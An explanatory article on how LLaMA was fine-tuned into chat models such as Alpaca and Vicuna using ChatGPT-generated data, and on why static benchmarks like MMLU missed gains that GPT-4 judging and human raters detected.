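# Chat models fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and why GPT-4 was made their judge

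## Chat models in early 2023 and the ways of scoring them

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the spring of 2023, several academic groups built their own by further training LLaMA, Meta's language model, on text written by OpenAI's models. Much of that text came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Users much preferred the new models to plain LLaMA, but they scored similarly on the standard tests of the time. Researchers needed another way to measure the difference, and because human ratings were slow and expensive to collect, they began asking GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, to grade the answers.

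### From a base model to a chat model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers make a base model by training it on a trillion or more tokens of web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A base model has had no further training.

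A base model continues text rather than answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. One prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation because the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would most likely be another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was guessing at the pattern of a random webpage.

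Users of base models learned to phrase prompts so that the answer would be the natural continuation. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Willison (2023) gives the example of typing "Here is a poem about pandas:" instead of "Write me a poem about pandas!", which would work with a chat model.

A base model may well still contain the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researcher Lambert gave a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush", then drifted to the governor of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Scoring the answers only on whether they include the name would give both models full marks.

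The simplest way to turn one kind of model into the other is fine-tuning on example answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers attached and carry on with next-token training, on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training lowers the quantity

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that the example contains. Nothing in this formula refers to quality. The model comes to write like its examples, so a great deal depends on who wrote them.

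Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgments about whole answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number r. In the formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on the method, sets out, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

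P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

In the last step, the model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Without one, the model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments.

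OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Lambert thinks this description suits light fine-tuning but fits poorly with today's leading models, whose later training takes up a growing share of the total. The models of early 2023 were fine-tuned very lightly, so by his reasoning the description suits them.

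### The releases of late 2022 and early 2023

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. Its announcement outlined how the company had applied the InstructGPT method to a model from its GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. ChatGPT was free to use, but OpenAI did not release the model or its training data, so outsiders could not inspect or retrain it.

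LLaMA arrived on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights (the learned parameters) under a noncommercial license to researchers whom Meta approved case by case. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues named two obstacles in *Alpaca* to building a good chat model on an academic budget: getting a strong base model and good example answers. Meta had now supplied the base model, and OpenAI's models could write the examples for a few hundred dollars.

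The events that followed took about a month. *Aligning open language models*, a Stanford lecture by Lambert, gives the dates used here for the four fine-tuned models below.

| Date (2023) | Model | Base model | Fine-tuned on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 | LLaMA (Meta) | none, it is itself a base model | nothing |
| March 13 | Alpaca (Stanford) | LLaMA | 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
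| March 30 | Vicuna (LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from several universities) | LLaMA | about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations |
| April 3 | Koala (UC Berkeley) | LLaMA | ShareGPT conversations and other dialogue data |
| April 12 | Dolly (Databricks) | Pythia | 15,000 examples written by people |

In *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, Wolfe groups Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All as imitation models, which are fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger proprietary model. Dolly and OpenAssistant instead used data written by people, which was slower to collect. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, published its 161,443 messages on April 15. More than 13,500 people had contributed to them.

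Meta's license barred the groups from passing on LLaMA's weights. Lambert explains that some of them got around this by publishing only the difference between their weights and Meta's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add this difference to its weights to recover the chat model.

### Answer keys, human raters and LLM judges

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) compared how LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna had been evaluated. Meta had scored LLaMA on academic benchmarks, Alpaca's developers had compared answers themselves, and LMSYS had used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna's answers. These three methods measure quite different things.

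A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The most cited one in 2023 was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. A model can take such a test without writing anything. On multiple-choice tasks, Touvron and colleagues computed the probability that LLaMA assigned to each option given the question, and counted the most probable option as its answer, usually after adjusting for length. Other benchmarks require writing that a program can check, such as a short fact that must match the key exactly or code that must pass tests. Scoring takes only computer time, and two laboratories that follow the same procedure should get nearly the same number. In principle, that number measures whether the model can pick out or produce the right answer, but not whether a person would find its explanation clear or whether it would stop when it had finished.

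Most requests to a chat model have no single correct answer to score against. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent and found that 45.6% asked for generated text and 11.2% for brainstorming. Researchers in translation and summarization had long scored free text automatically, mainly with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while ROUGE, in its usual form, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. These scores work passably for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share many words.

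Scoring an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer fails on open questions. Suppose the reference for the moon-landing prompt is "Astronauts flew a rocket to the moon and walked on it." "Long ago, brave explorers landed up there and left footprints in the dust" is a decent answer for a child, but it shares only "and" and "the" with the reference. The false answer "Astronauts flew a rocket to the sun and walked on it" matches ten of the eleven words. More references would help a little, but nobody can write down every good explanation of the moon landing, let alone every good poem about pandas.

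Human raters don't need a reference answer. In the usual method, pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same question without knowing which model wrote which, then picks the better one or declares a tie. People find this easier than giving scores, and they can do it for tasks they could not perform themselves. Lambert remarks that it is easy to judge which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation the gold standard for human preferences, but also "exceptionally slow and costly".

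Ouyang and colleagues noted that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but both groups of raters can share a weakness. ChatGPT was often too wordy, and OpenAI attributed this partly to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". A win with human raters means that they liked the answer, usually but not always because it was better.

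An LLM judge is a model that grades answers in place of human raters. Researchers give a strong model, in 2023 nearly always GPT-4, a question and two answers and ask it to pick a winner or declare a tie. They can also show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score. Comparing pairs can cost more, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For ten models and 80 questions, comparing every pair takes 3,600 calls to the judge, while scoring each answer separately takes 800. Lambert put the price of scoring one model at only about 50 cents on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, and about five dollars on AlpacaEval, a larger test in which a judge compares each answer with that of a fixed opponent.

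An LLM judge's verdicts are useful as a measure of human preference only to the extent that they match what people would have said, and the only way to check this is to ask some people.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

Pairwise comparisons give a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a given opponent. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. When the researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. A report of a win rate should therefore always name the opponent. It should also state how ties were counted, since some researchers leave them out and others count each as half a win.

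With many models, a table of win rates for every pair soon becomes hard to read, and some pairs may never have met. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, reduces the table to one number per model. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, one of 400 gives 91%, and equal ratings give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. By the same formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 points.

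In the original chess procedure, every player starts with the same rating, and the winner of each game takes points from the loser, with more points changing hands when the result is unexpected. With a step size of 32, a model that is 100 points ahead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss. Over many comparisons, the ratings settle roughly where predicted and actual results agree.

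This is the same curve the reward model uses, in different units. Both assume that a single number can capture how good a model or an answer is. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. One model may win on poems and lose on code, so its rating depends on the mix of questions people happened to ask.

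### A gap between preferences and benchmarks

OpenAI had already run into a conflict between these measures with InstructGPT. Raters preferred it to GPT-3 by a wide margin, but Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made it worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-token training back in, which brought the scores up to roughly GPT-3's level.

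Zheng and colleagues wrote that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are built on, but that MMLU and HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford, could not effectively separate the two. Anyone who used LLaMA and then Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, for ten minutes could see a large improvement, but the benchmark scores hardly showed it.

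## How a chat model is fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations

That improvement took little computing time. Meta used about 135,000 graphics-processor hours to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. LMSYS fine-tuned it into Vicuna in about a day on eight processors, or roughly 200 processor-hours. Most of the work went into the example conversations, and it mattered a great deal which model wrote the answers in them.

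### Alpaca's generated instructions

Alpaca's data came from a method in which a language model writes its own training examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had published it three months earlier in *Self-Instruct* (2022). They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. A program then repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and put them in a prompt. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions, as it had done with the moon-landing prompt instead of answering it.

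When prompted further, GPT-3 wrote an input for each instruction that needed one, and then an answer. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because when it wrote the inputs first, they tended to all have the same label. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

The program added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared word sequences, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. It also dropped instructions that mentioned things such as images or graphs, and answers that repeated the input. After this filtering, 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples remained.

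One author checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a test of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of an early InstructGPT model's 40.8. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest that the flawed examples still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 often rambled and failed to stop, so learning what an answer looks like may explain much of the gain.

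Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. Alpaca would therefore learn from a stronger model's output rather than its own, as GPT-3 had. They also simplified the procedure, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. They generated 20 instructions with each call to text-davinci-003, gave classification tasks no special treatment, and produced one example per instruction. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or about a cent each. Around 40% included an input, such as an article to summarize.

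The same 175 seed tasks were still in use in 2025, when *REFINE-AF* described a method that starts from them to generate instructions with Llama 2 and Mistral models.

### Vicuna's shared conversations

ShareGPT appeared in December 2022 as a free browser extension. People had been posting screenshots of their chats, often several for one conversation. The extension let them press a button to get a link to a web page showing the whole exchange, as *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022) explains. The site also had a public API, which let programs request data. An early copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes a command that listed conversations 50 at a time, with the newest or most viewed first.

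LMSYS used the site's public APIs to collect Vicuna's 70,000 conversations and paid nothing for the text.

ShareGPT stored ChatGPT's answers as HTML, the code browsers use to lay out a page. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes a similar collection. In one example, a short answer about the statistics program SAS sits inside tags that control line breaks and dark mode. A model fine-tuned on this text would learn to write the tags too, so LMSYS converted the HTML back to markdown, a simple notation that uses asterisks for bold text and hash signs for headings. It also removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations.

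Many conversations were too long for the model to process at once. LMSYS raised the limit from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and split longer conversations into segments that fit. In the larger version that Zheng and colleagues describe, 125,000 conversations became 257,000 training sequences, or about two each. Splitting keeps the later parts of long conversations, though a segment that starts in the middle may refer to earlier text that it doesn't include.

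### The masked loss

The fine-tuning formula for a single question and answer needs one change for conversations. Users and the assistant take turns, and the model should learn to write only the assistant's part. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve fine-tuning datasets, write the loss as

L = −Σ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁),

where tⱼ is the token at position j. The mask mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to one of the assistant's answers and 0 if it doesn't. LMSYS likewise computed Vicuna's loss only on the chatbot's output.

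Suppose a user asks what the capital of Tanzania is and then how long it has been the capital. Wang, Ivison and colleagues formatted such conversations as one sequence, with the mask below.

| Part of the sequence | Mask |
| --- | --- |
| Marker for the user, then the question about the capital | 0 |
| Marker for the assistant | 0 |
| The answer, Dodoma, and a marker that ends it | 1 |
| Marker for the user, then the question about how long | 0 |
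| Marker for the assistant | 0 |
| The answer, since 1974, and a marker that ends it | 1 |

If "Dodoma" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, it adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. The user's questions add nothing to the loss, even if they are just as hard to predict, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to write like a user.

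The masked tokens still serve as context. "Since 1974" makes sense only after a question about how long, which makes sense only after the first answer. The markers at the end of the answers have a mask of 1 so that the model learns when to stop. When someone uses the trained model, the software ends the reply as soon as the model produces one of these markers.

During training, the earlier answers in a conversation are always ChatGPT's. In use, Vicuna has to continue from its own answers, including any mistakes in them, and the training data contains no examples of that.

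### Settings and cost

Alpaca and Vicuna used almost the same settings. Vicuna's figures here are for the larger dataset.

| | Alpaca (7B) | Vicuna (7B and 13B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training sequences | 52,000 | 257,000 |
| Total tokens | 4.4 million | 370 million |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 2,048 |
| Sequences per adjustment (batch size) | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
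| Passes through the data | 3 | 3 |

The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Three passes over the data in batches of 128 take about 1,200 adjustments for Alpaca and 6,000 for Vicuna. Even Vicuna's 370 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the trillion Meta used to train LLaMA.

Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in the simplest way takes about 112 gigabytes, because the computer stores four 4-byte numbers for every parameter: its value, its gradient (which indicates how to change it) and two running averages. Nvidia's A100, the processor both groups used, has at most 80 gigabytes, so they spread the model over several. Longer sequences need even more memory. LMSYS dealt with that partly through gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed.

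Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. LMSYS put the cost of training Vicuna at about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion one. It reduced these costs from around $500 and $1,000 by renting spot instances, spare cloud machines that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any time. Software restarted the training whenever that happened.

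### Real conversations and generated instructions

The settings differ so little that the data probably explains most of the difference between Vicuna and Alpaca. Zheng and colleagues count an average of 373 tokens per answer in Vicuna's data and 65 in Alpaca's. This is partly because text-davinci-003, whose answers Alpaca was trained on, wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT, and Alpaca learned to write short answers too.

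Vicuna's sequences also average 2.9 turns, while every Alpaca example has one. Alpaca's examples therefore never include a user asking for a shorter version, pointing out a mistake or changing the subject. A person who uses a chat model for ten minutes will probably do at least one of these.

The requests were more varied too. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, found 41 languages in a ShareGPT collection and only one in Alpaca's data. User messages on ShareGPT averaged 94 tokens with a standard deviation of 626, while Alpaca's averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 15. The wide spread on ShareGPT means some messages were very long, most likely because people had pasted in code or documents. Wang, Ivison and colleagues mention requests for programming help, résumé formatting, pronunciation advice and fan fiction.

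ShareGPT's slogan invited people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", and few would bother to post a dull or useless one, so the data was not a random sample of ChatGPT use. This selection probably helped Vicuna by filtering out some bad answers, but it also means the data overrepresents conversations people enjoyed showing to others.

### Other sources of examples

Other groups tried different mixtures of training data. Koala's developers used 117,000 user interactions with ChatGPT, according to *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023). GPT4All's developers sent existing prompts, including questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They collected about a million answers in a week, as they recount in HackerNoon's *The Original GPT4All Model*. Peng and colleagues had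 GPT-4 write new answers to Alpaca's instructions. *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (2024) lists this among several offshoots of Alpaca's procedure.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
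| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca's instructions, new answers | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 168,864 | 358 | 70.5% |
| Dolly | people | 15,011 | 91 | 13.7% |
| OpenAssistant | people | 34,795 | 213 | 58.1% |

The two Alpaca rows make the cleanest comparison because their instructions are the same. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's nearly tripled the win rate. It also made the average answer two and a half times as long, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer. These figures can't show how much of the gain came from better answers rather than longer ones.

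Datasets of human-written answers gave mixed results. On this test, the data from OpenAssistant's volunteers came close to GPT-4's answers, while Dolly did worse than Alpaca. Dolly had fewer examples and much shorter answers than OpenAssistant, so its low score is weak evidence about human writing in general. With either dataset, nobody had to worry about OpenAI's terms of use.

### Permission to use the data

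Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's license was noncommercial, OpenAI's terms barred people from using its models' output to develop competing models, and the group considered Alpaca too unsafe for general use. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but left the data and code available.

LMSYS described its Vicuna demo as noncommercial and subject to LLaMA's license, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Hugging Face's *Koala* page lists the same three conditions for Koala's weights. LMSYS published its code and weights but had "no plan to release the dataset", and its announcement gave no reason. Without the dataset, nobody outside LMSYS could reproduce Vicuna exactly. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had to use a copy of ShareGPT data compiled by someone else.

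OpenAI's terms may not have covered ShareGPT data, though LMSYS implied in its notice that they did. Stanford had accepted the terms by using OpenAI's service to generate Alpaca's data, whereas LMSYS had collected text from another website. According to the Hugging Face card for the scraped conversations, the terms "do not apply to this dataset" because people who download it are not using OpenAI's service. That is a reasonable argument about a contract, but the card's curators are anonymous, and it does not replace a legal opinion.

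The same card is less convincing on privacy. It states that the conversations should contain little or no personal information because ChatGPT warns users not to submit any, but also that nobody has checked. People often ignore such warnings. ShareGPT users chose to make their chats public, but they may not have expected anyone to train a model on them. Yan and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers from their own collection.

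On the day LMSYS announced Vicuna, Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) relayed a report by The Information that Jacob Devlin had left Google over its use of ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT to train its chatbot, Bard. Google denied training Bard on such data. According to 9to5Google, The Information also reported that Google had stopped the practice after Devlin's warning, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

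### The end of ShareGPT and later collections

ShareGPT's operator disabled the command for listing conversations, citing "excess traffic", after the collection on Hugging Face had been scraped. By early 2024, users were complaining on the extension's Chrome Web Store page that it no longer worked. According to a later copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, ShareGPT is no longer maintained and API access has ended. The copies people made in 2023 are still in circulation.

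Researchers have since collected conversations more openly. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded anonymously. They gathered a million conversations between April 2023 and April 2024, and users didn't need an account, according to the Allen Institute for AI. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million conversations with 25 models, collected from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's site for comparing models.

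Asking users for permission first solves much of the consent problem, but people who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently. Yan and colleagues raised this objection and returned to shared links, which ChatGPT and its competitors now create themselves. They found the links through the Internet Archive and collected 142,808 conversations from five services. ChatGPT's answers in this set average 1,230 tokens, more than three times the average in the old ShareGPT data. A larger set of this kind, Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, has 244,484 conversations from nine services, including over 100,000 conversations from 2026.

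## Why static benchmarks missed what users noticed

Fine-tuning on conversations mainly changes how a model writes, and MMLU doesn't test writing at all.

### How a program scores MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Crowd workers without special training averaged 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%.

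For each question, a program writes a prompt that opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions (with answers) on a subject such as high school mathematics. Five solved questions follow, which are the same for every prompt in that subject. One example in the paper is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, followed by "Answer: B", the letter for 76. The question being scored comes last, and the prompt ends after its "Answer:".

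The program looks up the probability that the model assigns to each of the four letters as the next token, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer:

answer = the letter L among A, B, C and D with the highest p(L | prompt).

The scoring compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and ignores all other tokens. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.03, C and D 0.01 each, and an unrelated word 0.40. If the correct answer is B, the model gets full credit, although it would most likely have written the unrelated word. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the model would have written "Zygote". Such cases are rarer when five solved questions come first, because a letter is then the obvious continuation. The solved questions raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 37.7% to 43.9%.

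Hugging Face ran three scoring programs on the same models. The original program gave LLaMA-65B 63.6%. Stanford's version, part of HELM, gave it 63.7%, counting an answer only if the model would write the right letter, so "Zygote" would be wrong. The close match suggests that LLaMA-65B nearly always writes a letter after seeing five examples. A program from the nonprofit EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together, and gave only 48.8%. That put LLaMA-65B behind Falcon-40B, which it had beaten by about seven points on the other two programs. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still publishing scores from non-standard prompts, which makes the scores hard to compare.

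None of these programs requires a model to hold a conversation. The prompt is a document with an obvious next token, and base models learn to continue documents. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because they wanted to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining (the original next-token training) and considered generated text "notoriously difficult to evaluate". MMLU was a sensible test of what a base model knows, but people misread its scores as a measure of how good an assistant was.

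### The Federal Reserve question

Zheng and colleagues began chats with LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B by asking an MMLU question about what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. Both models correctly replied that the money supply increases. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life.

LLaMA's first example was "Increasing the money supply." Its second added a lower discount rate, and its third repeated the second and mentioned the money supply again. Vicuna wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Anyone reading the second answer would prefer Vicuna's, but a benchmark that stops after the first question would rate the two models equal.

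Vicuna's answer also wrongly claims that the Federal Reserve's purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Buying bonds raises their price, which normally lowers interest rates. GPT-4, the judge, still called the answer "relevant and accurate". The example is good evidence that Vicuna was better at answering a follow-up, but it doesn't show that Vicuna knew more economics.

### The same models on MMLU and MT-Bench

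Zheng and colleagues then tested ten models on both MMLU and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. To see how much the training data mattered, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on their full ShareGPT collection and on two smaller versions of it. One kept only the first question and answer of each conversation. For the other, they took conversations with at least three turns and answers from GPT-4, grouped them into 3,000 clusters by similarity, and kept the most central conversation in each.

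| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, full data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
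| Vicuna-13B, full data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 86.4 | 8.99 |

LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B effectively tied on MMLU, at 47.0 and 47.1. The gap is smaller than the 0.4 points or so that chance alone can move a score on a test of about 14,000 questions. On MT-Bench, however, Vicuna-7B scored more than twice as high. Between the two base models, LLaMA-13B beat LLaMA-7B by almost 12 points on MMLU but did slightly worse on MT-Bench, so its extra knowledge did not help it in chat.

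Fine-tuning on the 3,000 conversations raised LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Using the full dataset, which had 77 times as many tokens, added almost 10 more points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench. A small amount of data was enough to teach the model the style of a good answer, as judged by GPT-4. However, the small dataset's answers were written by GPT-4, while the full dataset's were a mixture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-4 may also have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

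Given these results, the claim that MMLU cannot tell chat models from base models looks too strong. Fine-tuning on the full ShareGPT data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points, as much as nearly doubling its size did. One plausible reason is that ShareGPT users had asked ChatGPT many exam-style questions. The gain was smaller for larger models. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that ShareGPT data added only 2.6 points to LLaMA-65B's score. The 3,000 conversations did raise LLaMA-7B's score from 0.22 to 0.32 on another static benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But a model that scored 47 on MMLU could be pleasant to talk to or nearly useless, and the score didn't show which.

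### Good at MMLU and bad at chat

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found the opposite case, in which fine-tuning improved MMLU scores but produced a poor chat model. *QLoRA* introduced a way to fine-tune LLaMA-65B on a single graphics processor, which made it easier to try many datasets. One was FLAN v2, a large collection of older language-research datasets rewritten as instructions. Another was a set of about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant's volunteers. The models trained on the OpenAssistant data were named Guanaco.

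Dettmers and colleagues measured chat ability on the 80 questions from Vicuna's announcement. For each question, GPT-4 scored the tested model's answer and ChatGPT's side by side, each out of 10. The researchers then expressed the tested model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

| LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on | MMLU (%) | Chat score relative to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 63.4 | not reported |
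| FLAN v2 | 63.9 | 48.4% |
| Alpaca's data | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| OpenAssistant data (Guanaco) | 62.2 | 99.3% |

The three fine-tuned models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Someone choosing by MMLU would pick FLAN v2 and conclude that turning LLaMA into Guanaco had made it slightly worse. The three models are within 1.7 points of each other on MMLU, while their chat scores range from about half of ChatGPT's score to nearly equal to it. The chat scores have margins of error of four or five points, far too small to explain that range.

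Wang, Ivison and colleagues found much the same with LLaMA-13B. FLAN v2 gave it 50.6% on MMLU and a 3.2% win rate against text-davinci-003. ShareGPT data gave it 49.3% and 70.5%. (They used no solved examples for MMLU, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.)

Dettmers and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the test. Like MMLU, FLAN v2 is full of short questions with definite answers. Its answers average 31 tokens in Wang, Ivison and colleagues' sample, compared with 358 for ShareGPT, so a model trained on it learns to answer tersely. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may have made FLAN v2 look somewhat worse than it was, but people would also be dissatisfied with a 31-token answer to a request for a travel blog post.

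### What the tests left out

Researchers have blamed several features of static benchmarks for the mismatch, and some explain the LLaMA and Vicuna results much better than others.

The biggest reason is probably that the benchmarks' questions are closed, unlike most requests to an assistant. Asking about realistic topics doesn't solve this. BoolQ consists of questions that people typed into Google, but it only asks for a yes or a no. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that BoolQ scores were a poor guide to which chat models people preferred.

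Short answers show little of what fine-tuning changes, and some scoring programs even penalized models for writing more. Hugging Face's leaderboard for openly available models cut off each answer to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, at the first colon. A model that began with "Let's work through this step by step:" would have lost the rest of its answer. Hugging Face reported in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that some models scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but did well on harder math problems.

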